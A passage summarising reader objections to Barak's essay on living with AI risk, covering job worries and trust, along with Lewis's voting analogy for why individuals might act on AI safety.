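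Readers objected to the title, and on January 1, 2026 Barak added a note saying that the title wasn't a guarantee. He predicted that AI will most likely improve life about as much as industrialization did, and recommended living as if things will be fine even though they might not be. One reader replied that an outcome doesn't need to be more likely than not to deserve attention. Most smokers never get lung cancer, but the risk is still a good reason to quit. Barak answered that people can control this kind of risk.

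Others said that Barak had missed young people's biggest worry, whether they will have jobs. Experts disagree so widely about AI that young people don't know what to prepare for, and one reader added that young people had little reason to trust someone who was making money from the technology. Barak accepted that the essay had covered only some of people's fears. A student who plans for the 90% of futures without a catastrophe still doesn't know which career to choose, because those futures could differ from one another almost as much as they differ from the present.

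Individuals can also have a small influence on what society does, which Lewis compares to voting. In an election with ten million voters, one person's chance of deciding the result may be around one in a million, but the result affects millions of people, so the vote can still be worth casting. The same reasoning can justify writing to a representative about AI or choosing a career in AI safety. Neither requires constant worry about extinction, which Barak, whose job was partly to reduce the risk, thought would make the work worse.
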